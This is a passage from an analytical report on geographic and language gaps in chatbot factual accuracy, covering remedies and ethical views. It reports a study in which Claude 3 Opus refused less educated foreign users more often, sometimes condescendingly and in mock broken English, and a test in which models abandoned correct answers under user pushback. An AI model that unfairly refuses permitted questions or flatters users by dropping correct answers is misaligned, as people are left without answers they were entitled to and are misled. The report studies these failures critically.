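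Although AI use is more common in rich countries, these percentages and the worldwide figure of 18.8% for the second quarter imply that roughly two-thirds of AI users live in the Global South, which has about 80% of the world's working-age people. The worldwide figure is much closer to the Global South's because far more people live there.

The share varies widely within each group. In the first quarter, it was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 41.8% in Qatar and 31.3% in the United States. Qatar combines heavy use of AI with the thin Wikipedia coverage and poor test results described earlier, so its residents may encounter errors about their own country more often than people in many poorer places.

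Microsoft bases its estimates on anonymised data about the use of its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, operating systems, internet access and population. The estimates may be less reliable where most people use phones that don't run Microsoft's software. Microsoft also counts a person who tried a chatbot once the same as one who uses it all day, so the estimates don't provide N, the number of questions.

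Microsoft also reports that about 70% of people in the Global North have basic digital skills, against 48% in the Global South, and that 90% of people in the North have internet access, against 66% in the South. Both skills and access affect how easily people can check an answer. The differences among chatbot users are probably smaller, because they are already online and have learned to use at least one digital tool.

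Attitudes toward AI may also affect checking. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports a Gallup survey of 37 countries in which optimism about AI outweighed concern. Trust varied widely, and worry was high in Western countries. Worried users may check more answers, though an opinion poll can't show whether they do.

Finding out what people ask about is harder. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD analysis, compares countries using web traffic data from the company Similarweb. Traffic data can show where a chatbot's visitors are, but not whether they asked about their local clinic or about a spreadsheet. A programmer in Lagos who asks only about code is almost never exposed to errors about Nigeria, so in an estimate of the loss from such errors, N should include only questions whose answers depend on facts about the place.

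The risk of a wrong answer also depends on which model people use. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes the spread of DeepSeek's free chatbot in Africa. In *Beyond Questions*, DeepSeek V3.2 lost precision on obscure subjects and GPT-5.4 did not. If cost leads people in little-covered places to use models that guess more about those places, they will get more wrong answers than tests of the best models suggest. The free version of an expensive model could have the same problem, so these results don't justify singling out DeepSeek.

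### Whether the answer depends on who asks

A model can also answer the same question differently depending on who asks it. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, all from early 2024. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and compared the results with those for the question alone. They drew the questions from TruthfulQA, which has 817 items, mostly about common misconceptions, and took 1,000 school science items from SciQ.

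The biographies varied the user's education, English and country of origin. GPT-4 wrote many of them, following instructions such as to describe someone "very uneducated" who speaks poor English. Others were real biographies of doctoral students, with identifying details changed. In one experiment, the researchers kept hobbies and other details the same and changed only education and country:

| Model and test | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
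|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81% | 80% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78% | 77% | 74% | 77% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 96% | 94% | 92% | 95% | 69% |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44% | 48% | 46% | 48% | 50% |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 89% | 67% | 74% | 77% | 66% |

Claude's accuracy on school science fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by only about a point for the more educated one. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama's results don't fit a simple account of bias against disadvantaged users. On SciQ it did nearly as badly for the more educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so the presence of a biography may itself have lowered its accuracy. On TruthfulQA it did better with most of the biographies than without one.

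The other experiments were also mixed. With real biographies of doctoral students, GPT-4 and Llama showed almost no differences between Americans, Iranians and Chinese. Claude was less accurate for the Iranians, but on TruthfulQA it was more accurate for the Chinese students than when it had no biography. With less educated users, GPT-4's accuracy on SciQ fell from 96% to 93–94% for all three nationalities. In a separate comparison, all three models were significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for people whose first language was not English.

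Some of Claude's drop came from refusals, which count against accuracy but don't mislead anybody. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused these users less often than it did when there was no biography, 0.03% compared with 0.19%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals and found that many of those to less educated users were condescending, and some mimicked broken English. Claude sometimes said it did not want to mislead the person, but answered the same question correctly for somebody else.

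They suggest that training on people's ratings may have taught models to treat users this way, but did not test this. A shortage of text about Iran is an unlikely cause, because the science questions were not about Iran and Claude could answer them for other users.

The study shows that some models could treat users unequally, but it is weak evidence of how often current chatbots do. The three models tested are more than two years old, and biographies written by a model can be caricatures. People also rarely introduce themselves with a paragraph about their schooling, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that chatbots with a memory feature may store such details from earlier conversations, which makes the set-up more realistic.

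Newer models still react to a user's location. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models requests unrelated to any place, along with one of 193 countries as the user's location. Without a location, the models almost never mentioned the country. When a short user profile included the location, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0% of responses to everyday requests, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.2%. Another model, asked for a metaphor about time for a user in Kiribati, wrote about the tide in Kiribati.

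An unnecessary mention of Kiribati could affect accuracy even though it is not itself a factual error. A model that adds local details nobody asked for has more chances to get them wrong, particularly about a place it has learned little about. Col and Chan did not check whether the details were true. The effect had no significant relationship with a country's GDP or internet use.

### The same facts in different languages

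The gap between languages is easier to establish, because researchers can ask the same questions in each. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of up to 33 models on climate science in 13 languages. allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026) reports average accuracy of 88.6% in English and similar accuracy in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili.

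Swahili speakers got nearly twice as many answers that were not correct as English speakers did, 21.7% against 11.4%. If all of these were false, and Swahili speakers failed to notice 60% of them while English speakers failed to notice 30%, Swahili speakers would believe almost four times as many false answers. The answers were about the climate, not East Africa, so the cause may be a shortage of web text in Swahili rather than a shortage of text about Kenya or Tanzania.

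The researchers also tested what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. All 15 models in this part of the study changed correct answers at least sometimes, and about eight in ten of those changes came at the first sign of disagreement. A user who doubts a correct answer and pushes back may therefore end up with a false one, so looking something up is a better check than arguing with a chatbot.

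In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) put 54 questions on school subjects, such as what causes the tides, to two sizes of Llama 3.1 in 12 languages, including Nepali, Haitian Creole, Tulu and Māori. For each question they listed words that a correct answer should contain, such as "moon" and "gravity". For four of the languages, bilingual readers also judged the answers and rated how much false information they contained, from 1 (none) to 3 (clearly incorrect).

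| Language | Expected words, small model | Expected words, large model | False information, large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94% | 97% | 1.09 |
| Farsi | Not given | 87% | 1.06 |
| Hindi | 51% | 77% | 1.13 |
| Hebrew | 27% | 69% | 1.44 |

The larger model's Hindi answers contained far fewer of the expected words than its English ones but hardly more false information. A student asking in Hindi would mostly have missed part of the explanation rather than learned something false. The Hebrew answers were both less complete and less accurate. Model size mattered a great deal, and students who use free tools may well get a smaller model.

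Berman and colleagues found that answers in languages with more speakers tended to contain more of the expected words. The relationship was loose, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, and Farsi did better than Hindi despite having about a third as many speakers. For Nepali, Haitian Creole, Tulu and Māori, they relied on software to look for the words in the original answers and in Google translations, so a correct answer in Tulu could fail because it used a synonym or was poorly translated.

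Translated questions have the same weakness. Zhang, Anjum and colleagues (2025) used Google's software to translate English claims into ten languages, including Amharic and Georgian, for *Poly-FEVER*, a set of 77,973 true and false claims. A model rated a sample of the translations out of 100, and the averages ranged from 88.9 for Amharic to 93.0 for Korean. Some of the apparent gap between languages in a translated test may therefore come from worse translations. People who write their own questions in Amharic avoid translation errors, but they may use dialects or spellings that no test includes.

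The same person can get less accurate answers both because of the language they use and because of the place they ask about. In NaijaFacts, the country in the question affected accuracy much more than the language did, so someone who wants official statistics about Nigeria would recover only a small part of the lost accuracy by asking in English. Someone who reads English well could recover most of it when asking about climate science or the tides.

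### Invented citations and places

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which errors of this kind reached official or quasi-official documents through AI-generated text or citations and embarrassed governments. Readers of such a document may act on evidence that doesn't exist, and officials have to check whether its other claims are sound.

Models get references wrong even on topics with an enormous literature, so an invented citation does not by itself show that a model lacked text on the subject. In Smith and colleagues' test, even DeepSeek V4 Pro's references on climate change were not fully reliable. The model scored much lower on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which suggests that scarce text can make the problem worse. A ministry that asks for studies of its own country's rural schools may run a higher risk of getting wrong references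 than one that asks about climate change.

To show that scarce text caused a particular case of invented references, somebody would need to give the same model the same task for a well-covered country and count the references it invents. Without that comparison, the more certain cause is that nobody looked the references up before publication. Any government with an internet connection can usually check in a few minutes whether a study exists.

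A chatbot could also send a visitor to a place that doesn't exist, and scarce text is not the only possible cause of this error either. Models in Wang and colleagues' test of city geography were slightly better at picking out the real places in Kabul than in London, so a visitor to Kabul is not necessarily at greater risk.

The consequences of an error could differ between places much more than the error rates do. A visitor who can't find a café in London will pass another within minutes. A traveller who goes to a remote valley for a hot spring or guesthouse that isn't there may have no transport back that day. In the formula, L would be much higher for the remote valley even if e and u were the same.

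### When an imperfect answer still helps

People also benefit from correct answers, and the benefit may be largest where libraries, doctors, lawyers and officials are hard to reach. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that low-cost AI tools can bring scarce expertise to millions of people through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. It cites gains that are already visible, such as faster medical screening, better weather forecasts for farmers and help for teachers with lessons.

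The argument is strong because the chatbot should be compared with what people would otherwise have. Suppose that a correct answer is worth $10 and that acting on a false one costs $20. With the error rates used earlier, and no declined questions, the chatbot is worth $8.40 per question in Verda and $6.70 in Tolma. But Verdans could get the correct answer from an official website with $2 worth of effort, so the chatbot leaves them only $0.40 better off. If Tolmans have no other source, they gain the full $6.70, far more than Verdans do, even though they believe three times as many false answers.

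However, the lack of a library, official or expert to ask makes a chatbot valuable and also makes its errors harder to catch. With these values, if users miss 60% of false answers, a chatbot that never declines has to be right about 55% of the time to be better than having no chatbot. If users miss every false answer, it has to be right 67% of the time.

Chatbots meet that standard easily on some questions about little-covered places and fall far short on others. Claude Opus 5 answered nearly all the questions on African politics and culture correctly, but even the strongest models in NaijaFacts got less than 30% of the Nigerian statistics right. If all the remaining answers had been false and users had missed 60% of the errors, the chatbot would have cost its users nearly $6 per question. The true loss would probably have been smaller, because some of those answers may have been refusals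 and many wrong statistics don't harm someone who is only curious.

The case for imperfect answers is strongest where the facts are the same everywhere, as with the symptoms of malaria, a maths lesson or how to store maize. It is weakest for local statistics, laws and current office rules, where models make more errors and the answers are hard to check. The World Bank's examples mostly involve facts that are the same everywhere or tools built for one task. For example, a forecasting tool that uses current weather data doesn't depend on how often training text mentioned the farmer's district.

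The World Bank's report also says that importing AI tools will not be enough and that countries must adapt them to local languages, institutions and data. Its related article, *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, adds that weak electricity, connectivity, data and skills limit what countries gain from AI.

Even when users gain overall, wrong answers can harm other people. The guesthouse owner who loses bookings gains nothing when a farmer learns how to store maize. Users who gain can also gain much less than they could. If Tolmans had Verda's error rate and caught false answers as often as Verdans do, their gain would rise from $6.70 to $8.40 per question.

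## What narrows the gap

Models answer almost equally well about richer and poorer places when they have a document that contains the answer. Web search often fails to find such a document for places with little online presence, so it can raise average accuracy without narrowing the gap. Training on more local text should help, but researchers have hardly tested this. If models decline to answer more often, they give fewer false answers about these places, but people who ask about them also get fewer correct answers.

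### Giving the model the right document

In WorldBench, Moayeri and colleagues tested one model, from the company Cohere, with and without web retrieval. Retrieval cut its mean error from 0.416 to 0.231. The gap in error between its best and worst income groups of countries fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about what random groups of countries would show. Answers took longer because the model had to search and read the results.

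This is a single system from 2023, and the test suited it because the World Bank publishes the same figures in the same format for nearly every country. A search for Chad's unemployment rate was probably about as likely to succeed as a search for Germany's. Few other local facts are as evenly available online across countries.

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for language models to check 600 news claims, most of them from the earlier Global-Liar test. The models judged each claim from memory, with a tool for looking up Wikipedia pages, and with the news story or fact-check that the claim came from. An answer of "unclear" counted as wrong.

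| Model | Source of facts | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Memory | 74.7% | 55.3% | 19 points |
| | Wikipedia tool | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19 points |
| | Right article | 99.7% | 97.7% | 2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Memory | 92.0% | 77.7% | 14 points |
| | Wikipedia tool | 63.0% | 34.0% | 29 points |
| | Right article | 99.0% | 98.3% | 1 point |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Memory | 89.0% | 75.3% | 14 points |
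| | Wikipedia tool | 88.3% | 72.0% | 16 points |
| | Right article | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1 point |

When given the right article, all three models scored 98% or 99% on claims about Africa. The articles more or less state whether the claim is true, so this was mainly a reading test. But it rules out trouble understanding text about Africa as an explanation for the gap.

The right document can also make up for a weaker model. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each ListQA question, and scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Gemma 4 31B, an open model that an organisation can run on its own computers, went from 16% to 81%, while the best model without thinking scored 37% from memory. Very small models gained less. Ministral 3 3B reached only 38%, partly because it struggled to extract several details from a table. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not break these results down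 by region, so the results show that average error fell sharply but not whether the gap narrowed.

Older evidence suggests that giving models a source text helps most with rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer, accuracy rose most on the rarest facts. The models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as did people who were given the same passages.

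### Finding the document

All three models that Coelho and colleagues tested were less accurate when they looked things up in Wikipedia than when they relied on memory, mostly because they answered "unclear" more often. Wikipedia is a poor place to check rumours. To check a claim that Vladimir Putin had criticised the lifestyle of rich Africans, GPT-4o looked in the article on Putin for sections on controversies and racism. It found neither and read the section on his public image instead. It correctly answered "false", although that section probably didn't mention the supposed remarks. A model that could search the whole web would probably have done better.

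A search can work better for well-covered facts even when every answer is available. Kandpal and colleagues used a standard keyword search to pick three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. This improved accuracy on facts of every frequency, with the largest gains on rare ones. But the search was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for facts with few relevant documents in the training text.

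A model that searches will answer correctly only if a page with the answer exists, the search finds it, and the model reads it correctly. Suppose the chances of these steps succeeding are 98%, 95% and 95% for the invented country Verda, and 60%, 70% and 95% for Tolma. Multiplying them gives 88% for Verda and 40% for Tolma. If the model scored 50% on Verda and 20% on Tolma from memory, search would double its accuracy on Tolma but widen the gap from 30 to 48 percentage points.

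Any of these steps can fail for a little-documented place. A land office may never have put its fees online. The only page that gives the fee may be an old blog post with the 2019 figure. The current fee may be in a Hausa notice that the search engine ranks below pages in English, or in a scanned PDF that the software can't read. A model that finds nothing may then fall back on its memory, which is also weakest for such places.

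#### Search-enabled chatbots in 2026

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that many chatbots with web search answered 94–96% of factual questions about same-day news correctly. They did worse in Hindi, which the study attributes to the systems that find the articles rather than to the models. Accuracy also fell to as low as 19% on imperfect questions, such as those with a false premise. People asking about a place they don't know may be more likely to make false assumptions.

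In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared the news outlets that search engines and models use. They wrote a question about each of 1,901 news events from nine countries and sent the questions to three search engines and four models with web search. For people asking from their own country in its main language, 41.3% of the news outlets the search engines used were domestic. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower.

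Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where more than half the outlets were domestic on every system. Across the nine countries, the domestic share was generally lower where fewer websites were registered under the country's own web domain. Kerche and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and a foreign report can be accurate. The events date from spring 2025, and the models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are older.

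AI answers about mental health also rely on sources from elsewhere. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of citations in AI answers, found that only 11.8% of citations for questions in Hindi and 11.3% for those in Spanish went to sites with a local country-code domain. The true local share is probably higher, since many Indian and Latin American sites end in .com. A foreign source may describe the symptoms of depression just as well, but it won't have the number of a local crisis line.

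A model can find a page in the right language and still misread it. Kerche and colleagues cite an experiment in which models answered 57.6% of questions correctly when given news documents in several languages, and 61.6% when given English translations of the same documents.

#### Restaurants that search did not fix

Some places have little coverage even in rich cities. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (Chen, Weng and Moro, 2026) tested five models' restaurant recommendations for 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. On average, 31.1% of the names matched no restaurant in the area. The rate was higher in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews and, other things being equal, in richer neighbourhoods.

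Of the restaurants named by GPT-6 Luna, one of the newer models, 24.3% were invented. Web search reduced this share significantly in only two of the five cities. The neighbourhoods with the most invented restaurants were mostly the same with and without search (correlation 0.88). Some restaurants counted as invented may be real, because the main database dates from 2024 and the matching excludes places too far from the neighbourhood. A check against 2026 listings left the ranking of neighbourhoods almost unchanged, but it does not establish how many restaurants were invented.

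Chen and colleagues then gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants near each neighbourhood and asked them to choose ten. The share of invented restaurants fell to almost zero. Each model made this choice for 320 imaginary users, so random choices would have picked each restaurant about 32 times. But an average of 41.5% of the restaurants on a list were never picked. The number of Yelp reviews predicted the models' recommendations far better than ratings did. A checked list would therefore stop a chatbot from inventing guesthouses in a remote valley, but the real ones there might still get no bookings through the chatbot.

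#### Whether search helps most where models know least

The evidence conflicts on who gains most from retrieval. Retrieval nearly removed the income gap in WorldBench, and it helped rare facts most in Kandpal and colleagues' test. But *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), which used questions about public companies from 15 stock indices, found that the gain depended on what the model already knew, so retrieval did not equalize accuracy between markets.

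One possible reason is that a model with some knowledge of a company can tell which of several similar names is the right one, or notice that a page is out of date. The quality of the documents could matter too. In the two tests where retrieval helped most in the areas where models were weak, a reliable source covered both common and rare facts. If document quality is the reason, search will narrow the gap for national statistics sooner than for local businesses.

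### Adding and repeating local text

Developers could also try to improve models' recall. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) links models' weaker recall of events in countries such as Brazil to the makeup of training data. It cites an audit of text, speech and video collections in which material from South America averaged less than 0.2%, and that share showed no sign of improving.

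Kandpal and colleagues estimate that making a training collection about five times larger usually improves accuracy only slightly. Adding text about neglected places should help more, because recall in small models rises fastest as mentions increase from roughly ten to a hundred.

Teaching a model these facts would take little text. Suppose a developer wanted a model to learn 1,000 statistics for each of 195 countries, and wrote each statistic into 100 different sentences of 20 words. That comes to 390 million words, or about 0.004% of a training collection of 10 trillion words. A large model might need more or fewer repetitions, but even ten times as many would be only about 0.04%.

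Collecting the facts would be much harder. International databases already hold most national statistics, but nobody has a table of every town's water charges and bus times. These figures also go out of date, and updating a model after its main training works poorly for rarely mentioned subjects. Repetition therefore suits facts that stay the same, such as the results of a 2006 census, better than current prices.

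Kandpal and colleagues suggest two other changes, which they did not test. Developers could train on a smaller collection several times, or adjust the training objective to give important facts more weight. Five passes would turn 20 mentions of a fact into 100, which should help a lot, but would turn a single mention into only five. The smaller collection would also have to keep the pages about little-covered places, and a developer could easily filter those out.

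### Training a model on one city's map

Wang and colleagues tested city geography in Beijing, London, New York and three less documented cities, and also tried to fix the errors. They turned map data into thousands of short questions and answers about places, areas and roads, and labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to make factual answers more likely and hallucinated ones less likely.

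Wang and colleagues' method, DynamicKTO, adapts Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). In KTO, a higher value of the setting β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. They used a different β for each kind of question: 0.1 for whether a place exists, 0.3 for how places relate and 0.5 for attributes such as a road's length. The table gives accuracy on Beijing, in a version of the test that allows the answer "Cannot Determine".

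| Training | Existence | Relations | Attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 36.2% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| Imitating correct answers | 38.3% | 35.7% | 29.6% | 34.5% |
| Ordinary KTO, best setting | 43.3% | 39.1% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| DynamicKTO | 57.2% | 42.6% | 46.0% | 48.6% |

Training with DynamicKTO took just over three hours on four high-end chips, about 3% longer than with ordinary KTO. The model lost some general knowledge, as its score on the MMLU exam fell from 69.2% to 63.8%. The method worked less well on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which improved from 18% to 24%.

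Llama may not have learned as much about Beijing as these gains suggest. No training example was identical to a test question, but the same large model invented the false place names in both sets. Llama could have learned to recognise the kind of names that model invents instead of learning which places exist. This can't explain the gain on attributes, where the wrong answers are false values, not invented names.

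Wang and colleagues published no post-training results for Cairo, Kabul or Sucre, so the experiment shows lower error in one famous city but not whether the method narrows the gap. The method also needs a good map, so there is less to train on where volunteers have mapped only the main roads.

### Declining more often

Developers can reduce false answers without adding knowledge by having the model answer only when its confidence is high enough. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about Verda and 100 about Tolma, and its confidence matches its accuracy. For Verda, it has 95% confidence in 60 answers, 70% in 30 and 30% in 10. For Tolma, it has 95% confidence in 20 answers, 70% in 30 and 30% in 50.

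| The model answers when it is | Verda: right / wrong / declined | Tolma: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| At any level of confidence | 81 / 19 / 0 | 55 / 45 / 0 |
| At least 50% sure | 78 / 12 / 10 | 40 / 10 / 50 |
| At least 90% sure | 57 / 3 / 40 | 19 / 1 / 80 |

The 50% rule prevents 35 false answers about Tolma but also loses 15 correct ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. The 90% rule prevents nine more false answers but loses another 21 correct ones. Either rule closes the 26-point gap in false answers. But the gap in correct answers grows from 26 points to 38, because the same rule makes the model decline to answer far more often about Tolma.

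The trade-off can be much worse in practice. With the Wikipedia tool, GPT-4o gave 7 wrong verdicts on Coelho and colleagues' 600 claims, down from 26 when it answered from memory. But its correct verdicts fell from 390 to 197, so it lost about ten correct verdicts for each wrong one it avoided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about 12 for each. Nobody had tuned these models to be more cautious, and a better-designed system should lose fewer.

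GPT-4o also withheld a verdict more often on claims about the Global South. It gave only seven wrong verdicts in total, so it must have called nearly all the claims it didn't get right "unclear". This implies that it gave no verdict on at least 74% of claims about the Global South, compared with at most 58% of those about the Global North.

An option to decline affects some models' accuracy much more than others'. When Wang and colleagues added the "Cannot Determine" option to their questions about Beijing, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 39% to 18%, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at about 35%. Random guessing scored 36% without the option, so many of the correct answers Qwen lost were probably lucky guesses, and its users would have lost little real information.

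Post-training often makes models overconfident. If a model assigns 95% confidence to an invented figure for Tolma, the figure passes even the 90% rule.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Main cost | Average error | Gap between places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Developers, and users who can switch it on | Slower answers and more computing | Usually falls | Narrows if the pages are equally easy to find |
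| A checked set of local documents | Any organisation that runs a chatbot | Collecting and updating them | Falls sharply for the facts covered | Narrows for the places covered |
| More local text in training | Developers | Collecting facts and training again | Changes little | Probably narrows, but untested |
| Further training on a place | Anyone with an open model, good data and a few powerful chips | Some loss of general knowledge | Falls for that place | Untested |
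| Declining more often | Developers, and organisations that write a chatbot's instructions | Lost correct answers | False answers fall | Narrows for false answers, may widen for correct ones |

Letting a model think before it answers is another option, and it narrows the gap somewhat for facts the model has already stored.

The best-supported remedy is giving a chatbot a checked set of documents. A single survey report contains the answers to 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions in NaijaFacts. A health ministry that gave a chatbot this report could in principle raise the chatbot's score from below 30% to around 80%, if the software could read the tables. Judging by Gemma's results with the right page, the ministry wouldn't need the most expensive model.

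This only helps people who use the ministry's chatbot. Somebody who asks ChatGPT the same question depends on OpenAI's search finding the report. The ministry can make that more likely by also publishing the figures on ordinary web pages, with the country, year and statistic in the same sentence, but it can't control how a search engine ranks them.

Searching and declining to answer work better together than separately. A chatbot could look for a reliable source first, answer if it finds one, and otherwise say that it found none and name the office that should know. Someone like Tolman would still have to go to that office, but wouldn't arrive with the wrong papers.

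## What developers and deployers owe

Developers build AI models, and deployers are organisations that use them, such as a council with a chatbot on its website. Both should at least find out where their systems are unreliable, and stop offering them for uses in which wrong answers do more harm than right ones do good. The law requires little of this so far. The European Union's AI Act has the most relevant rules, but they cover only certain high-risk uses, and lawmakers have delayed them until December 2027 at the earliest.

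### One update, four moral views

Suppose a developer could pay for an update that cuts errors from 10% to 5% for well-documented places and from 20% to 18% for all others. For the same money, the developer could instead buy local data, which would cut errors for the other places to 16% and leave the well-documented ones at 10%.

| | Errors, well-documented places | Errors, other places | Gap | Errors avoided per 1,000 questions about each |
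|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 20% | 10 points | |
| General update | 5% | 18% | 13 points | 70 |
| Local data | 10% | 16% | 6 points | 40 |

Someone who wants the greatest total benefit would choose the general update, which avoids 70 errors instead of 40. The best argument for this view is that every wrong answer reaches a person, and money spent on rare questions could have spared more people from errors elsewhere.

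But preventing the most errors does not always prevent the most harm. If users miss 30% of the false answers about well-documented places and 60% of those about other places, the general update prevents 27 unnoticed errors and the local data prevents 24. The local data does more good if an unnoticed error about a little-documented place is more than 1.25 times as harmful as one about a well-documented place. If people ask three times as many questions about well-documented places, that threshold rises to 3.75. So even this view can favour the places with less coverage, depending on how people use the chatbot.

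Under a minimum standard, the answers about each place only have to be good enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a similar view about money. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) summarises it as the view that what matters morally is whether people have enough, not whether they have as much as others. This suits a factual tool well, because a nurse in Ibadan needs the right child mortality rate and has little reason to care how accurately the chatbot reports Denmark's.

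Deciding where to set the standard is difficult. If it allows at most 17% errors, only the local data meets it. Both options meet a 19% limit and neither meets a 15% limit, so those limits give no reason to prefer one option over the other. The 2016 paper also argues that Frankfurt's original arguments have critical problems.

Giving priority to the worst served does not require a cutoff. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) defines the priority view as the belief that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them. Likewise, a benefit to somebody badly off counts for more because they are badly off, even if nobody else is better off. On this view, the local data is the better choice if avoiding an error for people asking about little-documented places counts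 more than 2.5 times as much as avoiding one for other people.

However, the people a chatbot serves worst are not always the worst off. Models do badly on Qatar and Bermuda, which are rich, and they gave a tenant in Sydney worse legal answers than one in Los Angeles. Parfit's view concerns how well people's lives go, so a developer who adopted it would have to consider income and access to other sources as well as error rates.

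Equal reliability is the most demanding view. The best argument for it is that developers sell these systems as general-purpose tools, often at the same price everywhere, so a subscriber in Lagos can fairly ask why the product works better for a subscriber in London. Egalitarians would prefer the local data, which narrows the gap to 6 points. If the general update were the only option, those whom Parfit calls strong egalitarians might reject it because it widens the gap, even though everyone gets better answers. Moderate egalitarians would regret the wider gap but accept the update.

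### The levelling-down objection

A developer could also close the gap by making the chatbot worse. If it gave more wrong answers about France and the United States until the error rate was 20% everywhere, the gap would disappear but nobody would benefit. If inequality is bad in itself, this change must still be an improvement in one respect, even though most egalitarians would oppose it because they also value accurate answers. Parfit's levelling-down objection is that the change would not be good in any respect.

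Some egalitarians accept that there would be. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who thinks that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everybody is. Temkin would not blind anyone, because he thinks equality is not all that matters. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he argues that egalitarians can resist the objection without seriously revising their view.

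One way to resist the levelling-down objection is to attack the principle that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for somebody. Suppose a policy changes who is born over the next century, and those people have worse lives than the people who would otherwise have existed. The policy still seems worse, even though it may be worse for no particular person. Parfit agrees that the principle is doubtful, but he finds the objection more plausible than the principle and so thinks the objection does not need it. He concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

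Another reply is that inequality is unjust when somebody wrongly brings it about, whether or not it is bad in itself. On this view, people who are worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but not to have others brought down. This fits AI fairly well, because developers help produce the gap through their choices of training data and tests. But some versions apply only within one community, or only among people who helped produce what they are sharing, so a farmer in Chad may have no claim on a company in California under those versions.

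Levelling down also happens in practice. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods for making software fairer often equalise groups partly by making the better-served group worse off. In their test on a standard dataset about people's incomes, an ordinary model made positive predictions for women much less often than for men. The usual correction raised the women's rate but lowered the men's. Setting a minimum rate for every group instead raised the women's rate to match the men's without lowering the men's, though it reduced overall accuracy somewhat.

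A developer can't fix a chatbot's factual errors just by adjusting the model's settings. A small adjustment is enough to produce more positive predictions, but learning Chad's fertility rate takes data. Mittelstadt and colleagues also propose accepting worse results for one group only when that is necessary to improve another's, and this rule does apply to chatbots. Making a chatbot give wrong answers about France wouldn't improve its answers about Chad, so the rule forbids it. The rule could allow slower progress on France, because engineers' time is limited and progress on Chad may need some of it.

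Developers should therefore release the general update if it is the only one available, since it gives everyone more accurate answers. But if exporters in Accra and Rotterdam compete for the same contract, an update that helps the exporter in Rotterdam much more could leave the one in Accra worse off, even with slightly better answers. So even people who see nothing wrong with inequality in itself have a reason to care about the gap in accuracy.

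After releasing the update, the developer still owes a minimum standard of accuracy, which has to depend on the use. An 18% error rate may be tolerable for questions about football but is indefensible for drug doses. Above that minimum, the case for prioritizing little-documented places is strongest where people are poor and have few other sources of information.

### Whether a general warning is enough

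Many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true and easy to add, and one could argue that adults who have read it can decide for themselves when to check an answer.

Users can't tell from the notice which answers to check. Suppose that acting on a false answer costs $50 on average and checking costs $7. With the error rates before the update, an unchecked answer costs an average of $5 for well-documented places and $10 for little-documented ones, so only people asking about little-documented places should check. If three-quarters of questions concern well-documented places, the average error rate is 12.5% and the average loss is $6.25. Users who knew only this average would never check, and those asking about little-documented places would lose an average of $3 more per question than if they had checked.

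A useful warning would be about the specific answer, for example that the chatbot found no official source for a figure and is giving it from memory. A warning on every answer about a country would be too crude. Claude Opus 5 did badly on African statistics but almost perfectly on African politics, so a notice that answers about Africa are unreliable would be wrong about the politics. People also tend to ignore warnings that appear everywhere.

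Developers can test a model to find out which answers are weak, whereas a user who asks one question about one district cannot. Without testing, developers may not know either, because a model's own confidence is often a poor guide after post-training. A general notice is therefore a reasonable start for a new product, but it is not enough once millions of people use it.

Nor can a warning protect people who never see it, such as the owner of a guesthouse that a chatbot wrongly describes as closed.

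### What the EU's AI Act requires

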